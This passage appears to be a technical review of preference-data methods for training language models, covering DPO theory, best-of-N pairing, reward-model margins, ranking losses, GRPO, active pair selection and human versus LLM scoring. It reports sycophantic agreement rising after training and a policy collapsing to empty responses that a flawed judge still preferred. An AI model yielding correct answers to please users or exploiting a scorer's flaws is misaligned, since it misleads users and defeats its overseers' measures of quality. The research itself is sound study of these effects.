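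It is unclear why Geng and colleagues did not have the same problem. When they repeated their test on OLMo 2 7B, their pairs matched the model's original preference data, scoring 55.0 against 54.8. Their policies were mostly larger, and they tuned the training set size and random seed, but neither difference obviously explains such a large discrepancy. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports another failure, in which pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model of the same family lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions.

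### Whether a policy can surpass its chosen responses

Under Pan and colleagues' formula, a policy can become much better than its chosen responses. They conclude otherwise from a special case in which $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model.

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 70% of the time. The chosen responses are correct 60% of the time and the rejected ones 40%. Treating all correct answers as one response and all wrong answers as another, the formula multiplies the policy's odds of being correct by

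$$\left(\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.4/0.6}\right)^{1/\beta} = 2.25^{1/\beta}$$

The policy's odds of being correct start at $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.33$. With $\beta$ at 1, they rise to 5.25, or 84% accuracy, whereas SFT on the chosen responses would pull accuracy down towards 60%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the odds are multiplied by over 3,000 and the policy is almost always correct. Real training stops long before this point, but the formula doesn't limit the policy to the quality of the chosen responses.

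Blank and colleagues tested whether the ratio predicts what a policy learns. They measured sycophantic agreement, which is how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Across 15 policies trained on data from different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen model's rate to the rejected model's explained 76% of the variation in the policies' rates. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training Olmo 3 7B on this pair raised its rate from about 12% to 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. SFT on the chosen responses in the full preference dataset raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

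A response that is better overall can therefore be worse in some respects. Geng and colleagues saw something similar with safety, where Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5B model. Training the policy to prefer the 3B model's responses to the 1.5B model's lowered its average score on three tests of resistance to such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the gap between the two Qwen models can account for only part of the drop.

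The formula cannot explain everything that Geng and colleagues found. In the experiment with bold headings, no training response had 81 sections, so the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is undefined for such a response. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, but they assume that training can adjust each response's probability independently. In a neural network, all responses share the same parameters, so a step that favours three sections over two can also favour 81. The preference data for Olmo 3 likewise contained no clear examples of sycophantic agreement.

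The remaining disagreement is about how much the chosen response matters once it is as good as the policy's own. Pan and colleagues found large gains from improving it further, and Geng and colleagues found small ones. Several differences in method could contribute:

- Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, while the largest effects in Pan and colleagues' results are on AlpacaEval 2, which rewards well-written answers.
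- The gaps in Pan and colleagues' data may all have been beyond the point at which Geng and colleagues' results levelled off. Changing the rejected response would then do little. The two teams used different scoring scales, so it is hard to check this.
- Geng and colleagues used a form of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length, with $\beta$ at 5 or 10. For a response of 700 tokens, this is similar to a $\beta$ of 0.007 to 0.014 in standard DPO, at least seven times smaller than Pan and colleagues' value. According to the formula, a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further beyond its chosen responses.
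- Their chosen and rejected responses also differed in the same way throughout the dataset, because the same two models wrote them all. Pan and colleagues mixed responses from many models, so the policy had a less consistent difference to extend.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### What this means for pairs from the policy itself

When the policy writes both responses, the chosen one can be only as good as the best of its own samples. That need not limit what it learns. Suppose the chosen response is the best of N samples and the rejected one is a separate random sample, so the two are independent. As before, let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given response. Then $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is $N u^{N-1}$, and the formula gives

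$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,u^{(N-1)/\beta}$$

This is the distribution of the best of $1+(N-1)/\beta$ samples. With five samples and a $\beta$ of 0.1, a fully trained policy would write responses as good as the best of 41 samples. Its responses would beat a random response from the original model 98% of the time, compared with 83% for the chosen responses.

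Rejecting the worst of N makes the ratio even steeper. It would be $(u/(1-u))^{N-1}$ if the two responses were independent. With the same settings, the formula puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring response the policy can write. Flaws in the scorer therefore matter more, because the formula maximises the score whether or not the score reflects quality.

Pairs from a single model avoid some of the problems with delta learning. The responses cannot both be far better than what the policy writes, as they were when a 72B model's responses were chosen over a 32B model's. The policy also cannot do well just by recognising the habits of the model that wrote the better response, because the same model wrote both. It can still learn any habit that the scorer happens to favour.

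Pan and colleagues tested whether including the policy's own responses helps. For 10% of the prompts, they sampled eight responses from the policy, took the best and paired it with the existing chosen response, marking whichever scored higher as chosen. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and using 20% of the prompts gave no further gain. When the chosen responses in the rest of the data were poorer, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. The larger gain, nearly 5 points, exceeds the entire effect of changing the rejected response's rank in their other experiments. Whether the policy would actually write a rejected response may therefore matter more than how bad the response is.

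Both views leave open which differences between two responses from the same model are useful. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports a test on mathematics problems in which Nemotron-4B generated all the responses and Nemotron-8B trained on them. Pairs with a correct chosen response and a wrong rejected one improved accuracy, but so did pairs in which both were correct, both were wrong, or only the rejected one was correct. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Much of this small gain must have come from something other than the correctness of the final answer.

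For pairs sampled from the policy, both views mostly lead to the same practice of pairing a good chosen response with a clearly worse rejected one. They differ on prompts for which every response is poor. LLM-jp-4's rule discards a prompt if its best response is rated 6 out of 10 or lower, which makes sense if the policy mainly copies the chosen response. If the policy learns from the gap, a response rated 5 paired with one rated 1 could still be useful, and the rule may discard data on the prompts where the policy has the most to learn.

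## How many responses to sample and how many pairs to keep

With a budget of 32,768 responses, developers could sample 16 for each of 2,048 prompts or two for each of 16,384. Sampling more responses per prompt yields more extreme responses but leaves room for fewer pairs. Results so far differ on how many to sample per prompt. Labels kept improving up to 64 responses in the West-of-N experiments, but policies trained with DPO got worse at 200. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain part of this trade-off for reward models. They assume that the scorer always picks the truly best response, so their theory covers which comparisons a dataset contains but not labelling errors.

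### What best-of-N pairs teach a reward model

A particular response $y$ is the best of N samples if no sample scores higher and at least one sample is $y$ itself. When no two responses have the same score, the probability of this is

$$P_{\text{best}}(y\mid x) = F(x,y)^N - F^-(x,y)^N$$

where $F$ is the probability that a random response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Any single response from a language model is rare, so $F$ and $F^-$ are almost equal. The result is then close to the response's own probability times $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is again the share of responses that score lower.

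A median response has $u = 1/2$. With five samples, its share of the chosen responses is $5 \times (1/2)^4 = 5/16$ of its share of all samples. With 16 samples, the ratio is about 0.0005. The table gives this ratio for other responses.

| Percentile of the response | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.5 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| 50th | 1 | 0.31 | 0.0005 |
| 75th | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
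| 90th | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 99th | 2.0 | 4.8 | 13.8 |

Pukdee and colleagues then work out which reward minimises the Bradley-Terry loss when the rejected response comes from a separate draw. It is the logarithm of the response's frequency among the chosen responses divided by its frequency among the rejected ones, the same ratio that determines what DPO learns. If the rejected response is a random one, the reward is approximately

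$$r(x,y) = (N-1)\log u + c$$

and if it is the worst of another N samples,

$$r(x,y) = (N-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u} + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every response to the prompt. Both rewards rise with $u$, so they put responses in the right order. However, they depend only on rank. Two responses of very different quality get nearly the same reward if the model seldom writes anything in between.

The margin between two responses is the difference between their rewards. The exact formulas also contain a bounded term, so the margin grows in proportion to N when N is large.

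| Rejected response | N | Margin of the 90th percentile over the 50th | Margin of the 99th percentile over the 90th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random response | 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Separate random response | 5 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Separate random response | 16 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Worst of a separate N | 5 | 8.8 | 9.6 |

A reward model trained on limited data makes errors, but it still orders two responses correctly if its error is smaller than the margin between them. Sampling more responses per prompt (a larger N) widens the margin between the best and the worst, which makes their order easier to learn. Rejecting the worst response instead of a random one helps most near the top of the range, where random rejection leaves very small margins.

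These formulas hold only when the rejected response is independent of the chosen one. In real best-vs-random and best-vs-worst data, both responses come from the same N samples, so the loss of a flexible reward model has no finite minimum, as with DPO on best-vs-worst pairs. The two kinds of data then have the same objective and differ only in which comparisons they contain.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the independent versions are still good approximations when N is large and the model's rewards are bounded. The mean squared difference in margins is at most a constant divided by $N-1$ for best-vs-random, and at most a constant times $\rho^N$ for best-vs-worst, with $\rho$ below 1. The second bound shrinks exponentially with N, but its proof relies on the sample eventually containing the very best and very worst responses that the model can write. A language model can write so many different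 responses that $\rho$ may be extremely close to 1, and the bound is then too loose to be informative at N = 5 or even N = 64.

### Fewer kinds of comparison

As N grows, the pairs also become more alike. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which both responses fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| N | All pairs | Best-vs-random | Best-vs-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
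| 5 | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.6 | 0.002 |

With 16 samples per prompt, pairing the best response with a random one still includes many middling responses, but they are nearly always rejected in favor of an excellent one. Pairing the best with the worst leaves middling responses out almost entirely. A reward model trained on either kind of data therefore has to extrapolate to rank two middling responses.

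Pukdee and colleagues measure the range of comparisons with a quantity they call connectivity. Take two reward functions, $f$ and $g$, and let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the margins they give to a pair. Connectivity is the smallest value that this ratio can take:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

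If $\lambda$ is low, two reward functions can agree on almost all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs, so the training pairs are not enough to determine which function is right.

The proof that connectivity falls is weaker than the proof that margins grow. When the rejected response is drawn separately at random, the upper bound on $\lambda$ falls as N rises, but only to a fixed floor, because every response still appears in comparisons with the best ones. When the rejected response is the worst of N, the stated bound falls only slightly, towards a constant. Connectivity must still shrink in this case if the reward model can change the reward of one response without affecting the others. Two reward functions that differ only on a middling response agree on every pair that excludes it, and when N is large, nearly all pairs exclude it.

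For a separate random rejected response, Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model orders correctly. After training on $n$ pairs, with high probability and for any $k > 0$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; P\Big(\Big|\log\frac{F(x,y)}{F(x,y')}\Big| \ge k + \frac{M}{N}\Big) - \frac{D\,C(n)}{N^2k^2\lambda}$$

where $M$ and $D$ are constants, and $C(n)$ measures how flexible the reward model is for the amount of data and shrinks as $n$ grows. The last term is the cost of learning from a limited dataset. A larger N reduces it through $N^2$ and increases it through $\lambda$. When pairs are scarce, $C(n)$ is large and wider margins are worth a lot. When they are plentiful, there is little left to gain. The bound cannot tell developers which N to use, because they do not know the constants.

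### Two tests of the trade-off

The first test used artificial data in which 16 items served as both prompts and responses. A small neural network defined the true reward, and the rejected response was a separate random item. With few pairs, larger N gave more accurate reward models. With 8,192 pairs or more, N = 2 was at least as good as any larger value, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent.

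The trade-off is unusually severe here because there are only 16 possible responses. At N = 8, the best response is the chosen one in about 40% of pairs, and a response from the bottom half is chosen in only 0.4%. The test pairs covered all responses equally, so the missing comparisons hurt the test results as much as possible.

In the other, more realistic test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered UltraFeedback prompts, and scores from a Skywork reward model served as the true reward. Pukdee and colleagues then trained a simple reward model, a linear layer on top of a frozen copy of Llama. Larger N again helped when pairs were scarce. Training on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but it required generating twice as many responses (32,768 rather than 16,384).

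N = 2 never overtook the larger values of N on the UltraFeedback test pairs, although it did on the artificial data. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that accuracy on the UltraFeedback pairs depends less on comparisons across the whole range. Best-vs-worst was more accurate than best-vs-random with few pairs and about equally accurate with many, as we would expect if the main benefit of best-vs-worst is wider margins. The pattern was broadly the same when three other models wrote the responses, with more noise at small sample sizes.

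### Choosing N and the responses to sample

Pukdee and colleagues advise developers to sample more responses per prompt when labels are the bottleneck and fewer when generation is. If people have to label the data, each pair should be as informative as possible. If an LLM judge can label it cheaply, developers can spread the same number of responses over more prompts. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a recipe of the second kind, in which a judge model rates only four responses per prompt. The advice for human labels counts a choice among 16 responses as one label, although finding the best by pairwise comparison takes 15 comparisons.

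Developers can also change which responses they sample. The margin between two responses depends on how many others rank between them, so adding responses there makes the two easier to tell apart. This widens the margins that matter, whereas sampling more responses overall widens all of them.

Which part of the quality range to sample from depends on the task. For safety, a reward model mainly has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, so Pukdee and colleagues recommend sampling many responses that are mediocre but not dangerous. They recommend nearly correct solutions for reasoning, and samples spread over the middle and upper parts of the range for general use.

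They tested this on datasets of 512 pairs, each matching the best of four responses with a random one. To favour one part of the score range, they kept every response whose score fell within a chosen band of 30 percentiles and only a fifth of the others, which raised the band's share of the sample from 30% to 68%. They also tried the reverse, making responses in the band rarer.

On the safety dataset, favouring low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement, and favouring high-scoring ones did substantial harm. Favouring high-scoring responses also hurt on GSM8K, but the best result there came from making medium-scoring responses rarer. This seems to contradict the advice on near-correct solutions. The proposed explanation is that the model was already strong, so its medium-scoring responses were about as good as the correct solutions in the test pairs, and the useful near misses had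 lower scores. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell when the samples were concentrated in the middle or upper part of the score range. The theory fits all three results, but it fits GSM8K only once the scores are known, so it is less useful as a guide in advance. The method also requires scoring responses before deciding whether to keep them.

### Keeping every pair with a wide enough gap

Best-vs-worst pairing samples and scores N responses but keeps only two. In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) instead keep every pair whose score gap exceeds a threshold. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from a Llama 2 7B model after SFT and scored each with a reward model, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt. They kept a pair if the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred was above a threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, equivalent to score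 gaps of 1.39, 1.73 and 2.20. The table shows the results of DPO with prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The win rate is against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 300 AlpacaEval questions.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | MT-Bench score | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| Original pairs from the dataset | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3 |
| Best-vs-random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0 |
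| Best-vs-worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5 |
| All with a gap above 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 |
| All with a gap above 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 |
| All with a gap above 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 |

The threshold rule did better than best-vs-worst on both measures. But each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so only the largest difference, 7 points, is unlikely to be chance. Every run made four passes over its data, so the run with 63,938 pairs also trained for about six times as many steps as the best-vs-worst run. When Khaki and colleagues reduced the strictest dataset to 10,300 pairs, its MT-Bench score was 5.37, almost the same as the 5.34 for best-vs-worst. This suggests that the number of pairs explains most of the threshold rule's advantage, although they conclude that it does not.

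More pairs did not always help. On prompts from WebGPT, lowering the threshold from 1.73 to 1.39 doubled the number of pairs to 70,510 but reduced the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%. Even the most lenient threshold kept only about 5% of the possible pairs on the Anthropic prompts, mostly from prompts with widely spread scores.

In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) compared three ways of pairing the same responses: the best with the worst, the best with each of the others, and all possible pairs. For each prompt, they combined the four original UltraFeedback responses with five from a Llama 3 8B model, scored them with ArmoRM and kept eight: the top two, the bottom two and four from the rest. They then trained Qwen2 0.5B and Mistral 7B.

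Pairing the best response with all the others worked better than pairing it only with the worst, and using all pairs added little more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "trivial negatives", responses so poor that the policy learns little from rejecting them. The finding conflicts with the RS-DPO results, in which best-vs-random did worse than best-vs-worst, because best-vs-random has the same loss, averaged over many draws, as pairing the best response with all the others. The results may differ because Khaki and colleagues drew one rejected response per prompt, while Zhao and colleagues used all seven, so a single unlucky draw mattered less.

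### Training on the whole ranking

Treating a ranking as a set of separate pairs ignores the fact that the pairs overlap. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to complete rankings. It describes a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response from all K, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking three responses in that order is

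$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} \approx 0.67\times 0.73 \approx 0.49$$

Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of DPO from this model. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss for one prompt is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp\big(\beta h_\theta(x,y_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp\big(\beta h_\theta(x,y_j)\big)}$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels at every step, as it does for a pair. With two responses, the formula is the ordinary DPO loss.

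Other ranking losses come from search engines, which also have to put the best items first. *LiPO* (2024) treats preference training as a problem of this kind and shows that several existing methods are special cases. One version weights each pair by how much swapping the two responses would change the quality of the ranking. Zhao and colleagues' own method optimises a smooth approximation of NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality that multiplies the value of each item by a discount for its position:

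$$\text{discount at position } i = \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

The discount differs by 0.37 between the first and second positions but by only 0.04 between the fourth and fifth, so the loss concentrates on the top of the list without discarding the rest. In the paper's experiments, it beat both the Plackett-Luce loss and DPO with each of the three pairing rules. Unlike standard DPO, it uses the scores themselves and not only their order, so it can distinguish a narrow win from a clear one.

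A complete ranking also contains many near-ties that the scorer may have put in the wrong order. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) adds protection against these errors. The worst-case ranking is easy to find because it reverses the policy's current order.

With several scorers, a complete ranking may not exist. One response might be more accurate and another safer, while both are better than a third. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all rankings that agree with the known comparisons. This example has two such rankings, since either of the better responses could come first. The policy can then learn that both beat the third response without learning an arbitrary order between them.

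### Group-relative reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, also samples several responses per prompt but makes no pairs. It gives each response an advantage $A_i$, usually its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, compare its update with that of DPO and write the main part as

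$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \propto \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big]$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The bread example shows how this differs from the other methods. The five scores of 9, 8, 6, 6 and 2 have an average of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 2.4, so the advantages are 1.17, 0.75, −0.08, −0.08 and −1.75. In DPO, every pair initially pushes its two responses equally hard in opposite directions, so adding up the pushes on each response gives weights that can be compared with these advantages. The table shows the weights at the first training step, scaled so that response A has a weight of 1. The ranking loss weights are averaged over the two possible orders of C and D.

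| Response | Score | Best-vs-worst | Best-vs-random, average | All pairs | Plackett-Luce ranking | Group-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| C | 6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| D | 6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| E | 2 | −1 | −0.25 | −1 | −1.60 | −1.5 |

Response B is nearly as good as A. Best-vs-worst leaves B out, and best-vs-random lowers its probability as strongly as E's. The other three methods raise B's probability. Only the group-relative weights depend on the size of the scores. If E had scored 5 instead of 2, it would still be last and the other columns would stay the same, but its group-relative weight would shrink from −1.5 to −0.8. This dependence on score size helps if the scores are meaningful but hurts if the scorer uses its scale inconsistently.

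DPO and GRPO differ after the first step. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly, and it normally reuses a fixed dataset. GRPO samples and scores new responses throughout training, which takes more compute but keeps the data on-policy. Neither method gets a training signal from a prompt whose responses all have the same score.

Training on preference pairs overlaps with reinforcement learning. *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives a reinforcement learning method from rankings of sampled responses, and this method reduces to DPO when there are two samples. Training on pairs can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning, as it did for Olmo 3.

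### Choosing pairs before anyone scores them

Best-vs-worst pairing requires a rating for every response. Active selection tries to avoid this by predicting which pair would be most useful and having the scorer judge only those two responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several active selection methods with the usual pairing rules. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 open models wrote one response each. A reward model predicted the quality of every response and how uncertain each prediction was, and it was retrained as an LLM judge supplied new labels.

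Two new methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are designed to select pairs with a wide gap in quality. DRTS draws a plausible score for each response from the reward model's predictions and selects the response with the highest score. It then draws a separate set of scores and selects the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB selects the pair whose gap would be widest under optimistic assumptions. An older method, DTS, is designed to find the best responses, so it often pairs two good ones. The table shows how many points Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained after DPO, and how many points a reward model trained on the same pairs gained on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

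| Pairing rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against a random one | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best-vs-worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DTS | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Best-vs-worst did far better than random pairs, mostly because of gains on AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, but it lowered the IFEval score by 1.6 points. The gap-seeking methods did at least as well overall with two judgements per prompt instead of 30, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs were enough to beat 60,000 random ones. However, all 30 models still have to answer every prompt, so these methods don't reduce the amount of generation.

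The results for the two Qwen models fit the theory about the range of comparisons. Always comparing the same two models gave the best policy but by far the worst reward model. A reward model has to rank many kinds of responses, and this dataset contained only one kind of comparison. The pairs also worked much less well with SimPO and another alternative to DPO.

Active selection was less useful when the policy wrote all the responses. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested it in online DPO, where developers sample and label new responses throughout training. They first chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, measured by the average negative log-probability of its responses. From the responses to these prompts, they chose the pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implicit reward, $\beta h_\theta$. A judge then decided which response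 in each pair was better. The judge's scores played no part in choosing the pairs, so the study did not test best-vs-worst selection.

They trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using judges that ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to GPT-5. Active selection did not reliably beat random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long (181 seconds compared with 9). The table shows some of the harmlessness results, averaged over three runs. The win rate is against the SFT model, according to the same judge that labelled the training pairs. The last two columns show the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

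| Judge | Policy | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, active (%) | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Beaver 7B | Gemma 2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 72.7 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

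Active selection did prevent some collapses. With random pairs, Gemma 2B lost around 10 points of benchmark accuracy on average under either of two judges, but it lost almost nothing with active selection. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a few runs failed badly while others were fine. The benefits were much smaller with the other models, and Oh and colleagues do not recommend the method as a default.

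They suggest that random pairs do well because responses from the current policy are already informative. The results probably also differ from those of *ActiveUltraFeedback* because its 30 models produce responses that vary much more in quality than one policy's, so selecting pairs carefully can help more.

The win rates did not reliably show these failures. With DeBERTa as the judge, Qwen3 1.7B won nearly 98% of comparisons while losing 5 points on the benchmarks. In one run with Gemma 2B and Beaver 7B, a reward model trained for safety, responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge still preferred these empty responses to the original model's responses more than 70% of the time.

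## Human annotators, reward models and LLM judges as scorers

Developers can have people, reward models or LLM judges score the responses, and many projects combine them. If a scorer gives empty responses the highest scores, a policy can learn to write nothing, and no pairing rule will prevent this.

People are the source of the preferences that the policy is supposed to learn. They can notice faults that a reward model's training data doesn't cover, and they can look up facts or run code before deciding. Reward models and LLM judges cost much less and can score hundreds of responses per prompt. A reward model is the fastest scorer and gives the same response the same score every time. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, estimate that it needs about as much computation as generating one token, whereas a judge that explains its verdict may need to generate hundreds.

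LLM judges are slower but more flexible. Developers can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt, and the judge can work through a difficult answer before rating it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares several judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o picked the correct one 59.8% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 74.8% at low effort and 86.2% at high effort. But long reasoning is not essential for high accuracy, since the paper's own reward model, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 80.0% without it.

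Scorers also differ in whether their scores can be compared across prompts. Wang and colleagues' best reward model, trained with a Bradley-Terry loss, gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on one benchmark. A score of −5 from this model can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Such relative scores are enough for pairing the best response with the worst. A rule that requires a minimum top score, like LLM-jp-4's, needs a scorer whose scores mean the same thing for every prompt, such as an LLM judge with a defined scale or a model trained to predict people's ratings.

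### Counting the judgements

Rating each of N responses once takes N judgements and identifies both the best and the worst. But human annotators' ratings are hard to check. If most responses deserve a 7 or an 8 out of 10, an annotator who always gives one of those scores can pass the quality checks without reading anything. For this reason, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, switched from asking for ratings from 1 to 10 to asking which response was best.

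Finding the best of N responses takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons, because every other response has to lose at least once. A knockout tournament uses this number, as *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) points out. Finding the worst as well takes only about half as many more comparisons, using a second bracket for the first-round losers as in *West-of-N*. With eight responses, there are four comparisons in the first round, three among the winners and three among the losers, for a total of ten.

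| Goal | Comparisons | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | N − 1 | 7 | 63 |
| Best and worst (even N) | 3N/2 − 2 | 10 | 94 |
| Every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 |

In a knockout tournament to find the best of $N$ responses, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of $N$, while the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $N$ (*Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, 2017). Eight responses need three rounds, with four, two and one comparisons. Some accounts give $\log_2 N$ as the number of comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. Three comparisons could involve at most six of the eight responses, so at least two would never be judged.

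These counts assume that every comparison is right. If each is independently right 75% of the time, the best of eight responses wins all three rounds only $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$ of the time. Because later rounds have fewer matches, the 2017 paper recommends repeating those matches more often. Deciding each semi-final by three comparisons and the final by five takes 15 comparisons instead of 7 and raises the chance to 57%. Repetition helps less when one LLM judge does all the comparisons, since it may make the same mistake each time. A tournament that misses the best response can still produce a correctly ordered pair.

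Liu and colleagues' annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, and each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70. A team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Finding the best and worst of eight responses to each of 60,000 prompts would take 600,000 comparisons, which at those rates would cost between $60,000 and $420,000 and take four to six years. By comparison, GPT-4o's annotations for Tülu 3 cost less than 4 cents per prompt. Projects that rely on people therefore usually show them only two responses per prompt and leave searching larger samples to models.

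### How HelpSteer2-Preference collected human labels

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA hired annotators through the company Scale AI and showed them a prompt with two responses. The annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose one of seven options, six for marking either response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and one for marking neither as valid. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. Finally, the annotators explained their choice in writing.

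Three to five people judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues coded each preference from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), then averaged the three answers closest to each other and rounded the result. They discarded the 10% of pairs in which those three answers spanned more than two points. For example, answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. They also discarded another 22% of pairs because the average rounded to zero. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs.

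Quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements most. The annotators' kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers and 0.878 after all the filtering. Most of that increase is built into the method, since keeping the three most similar answers removes disagreement whatever its cause, so 0.489 is the better guide to how well people agree.

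#### Ratings and preferences

The same people rated the responses and gave preferences between them, so the dataset allows an unusually direct comparison of the two formats. Ratings and preferences mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale therefore misses many differences that people can see when they compare responses directly.

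Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on each kind of data. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known labels.

| Training data and method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences with the multiplied loss | 93.7 |
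| Preferences with written reasons | 88.1 |

The multiplied loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $m$ is 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. A strong preference then counts as much as three slight ones. With this change, preferences were about as useful as ratings, and using both worked best. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses everything the annotators recorded.

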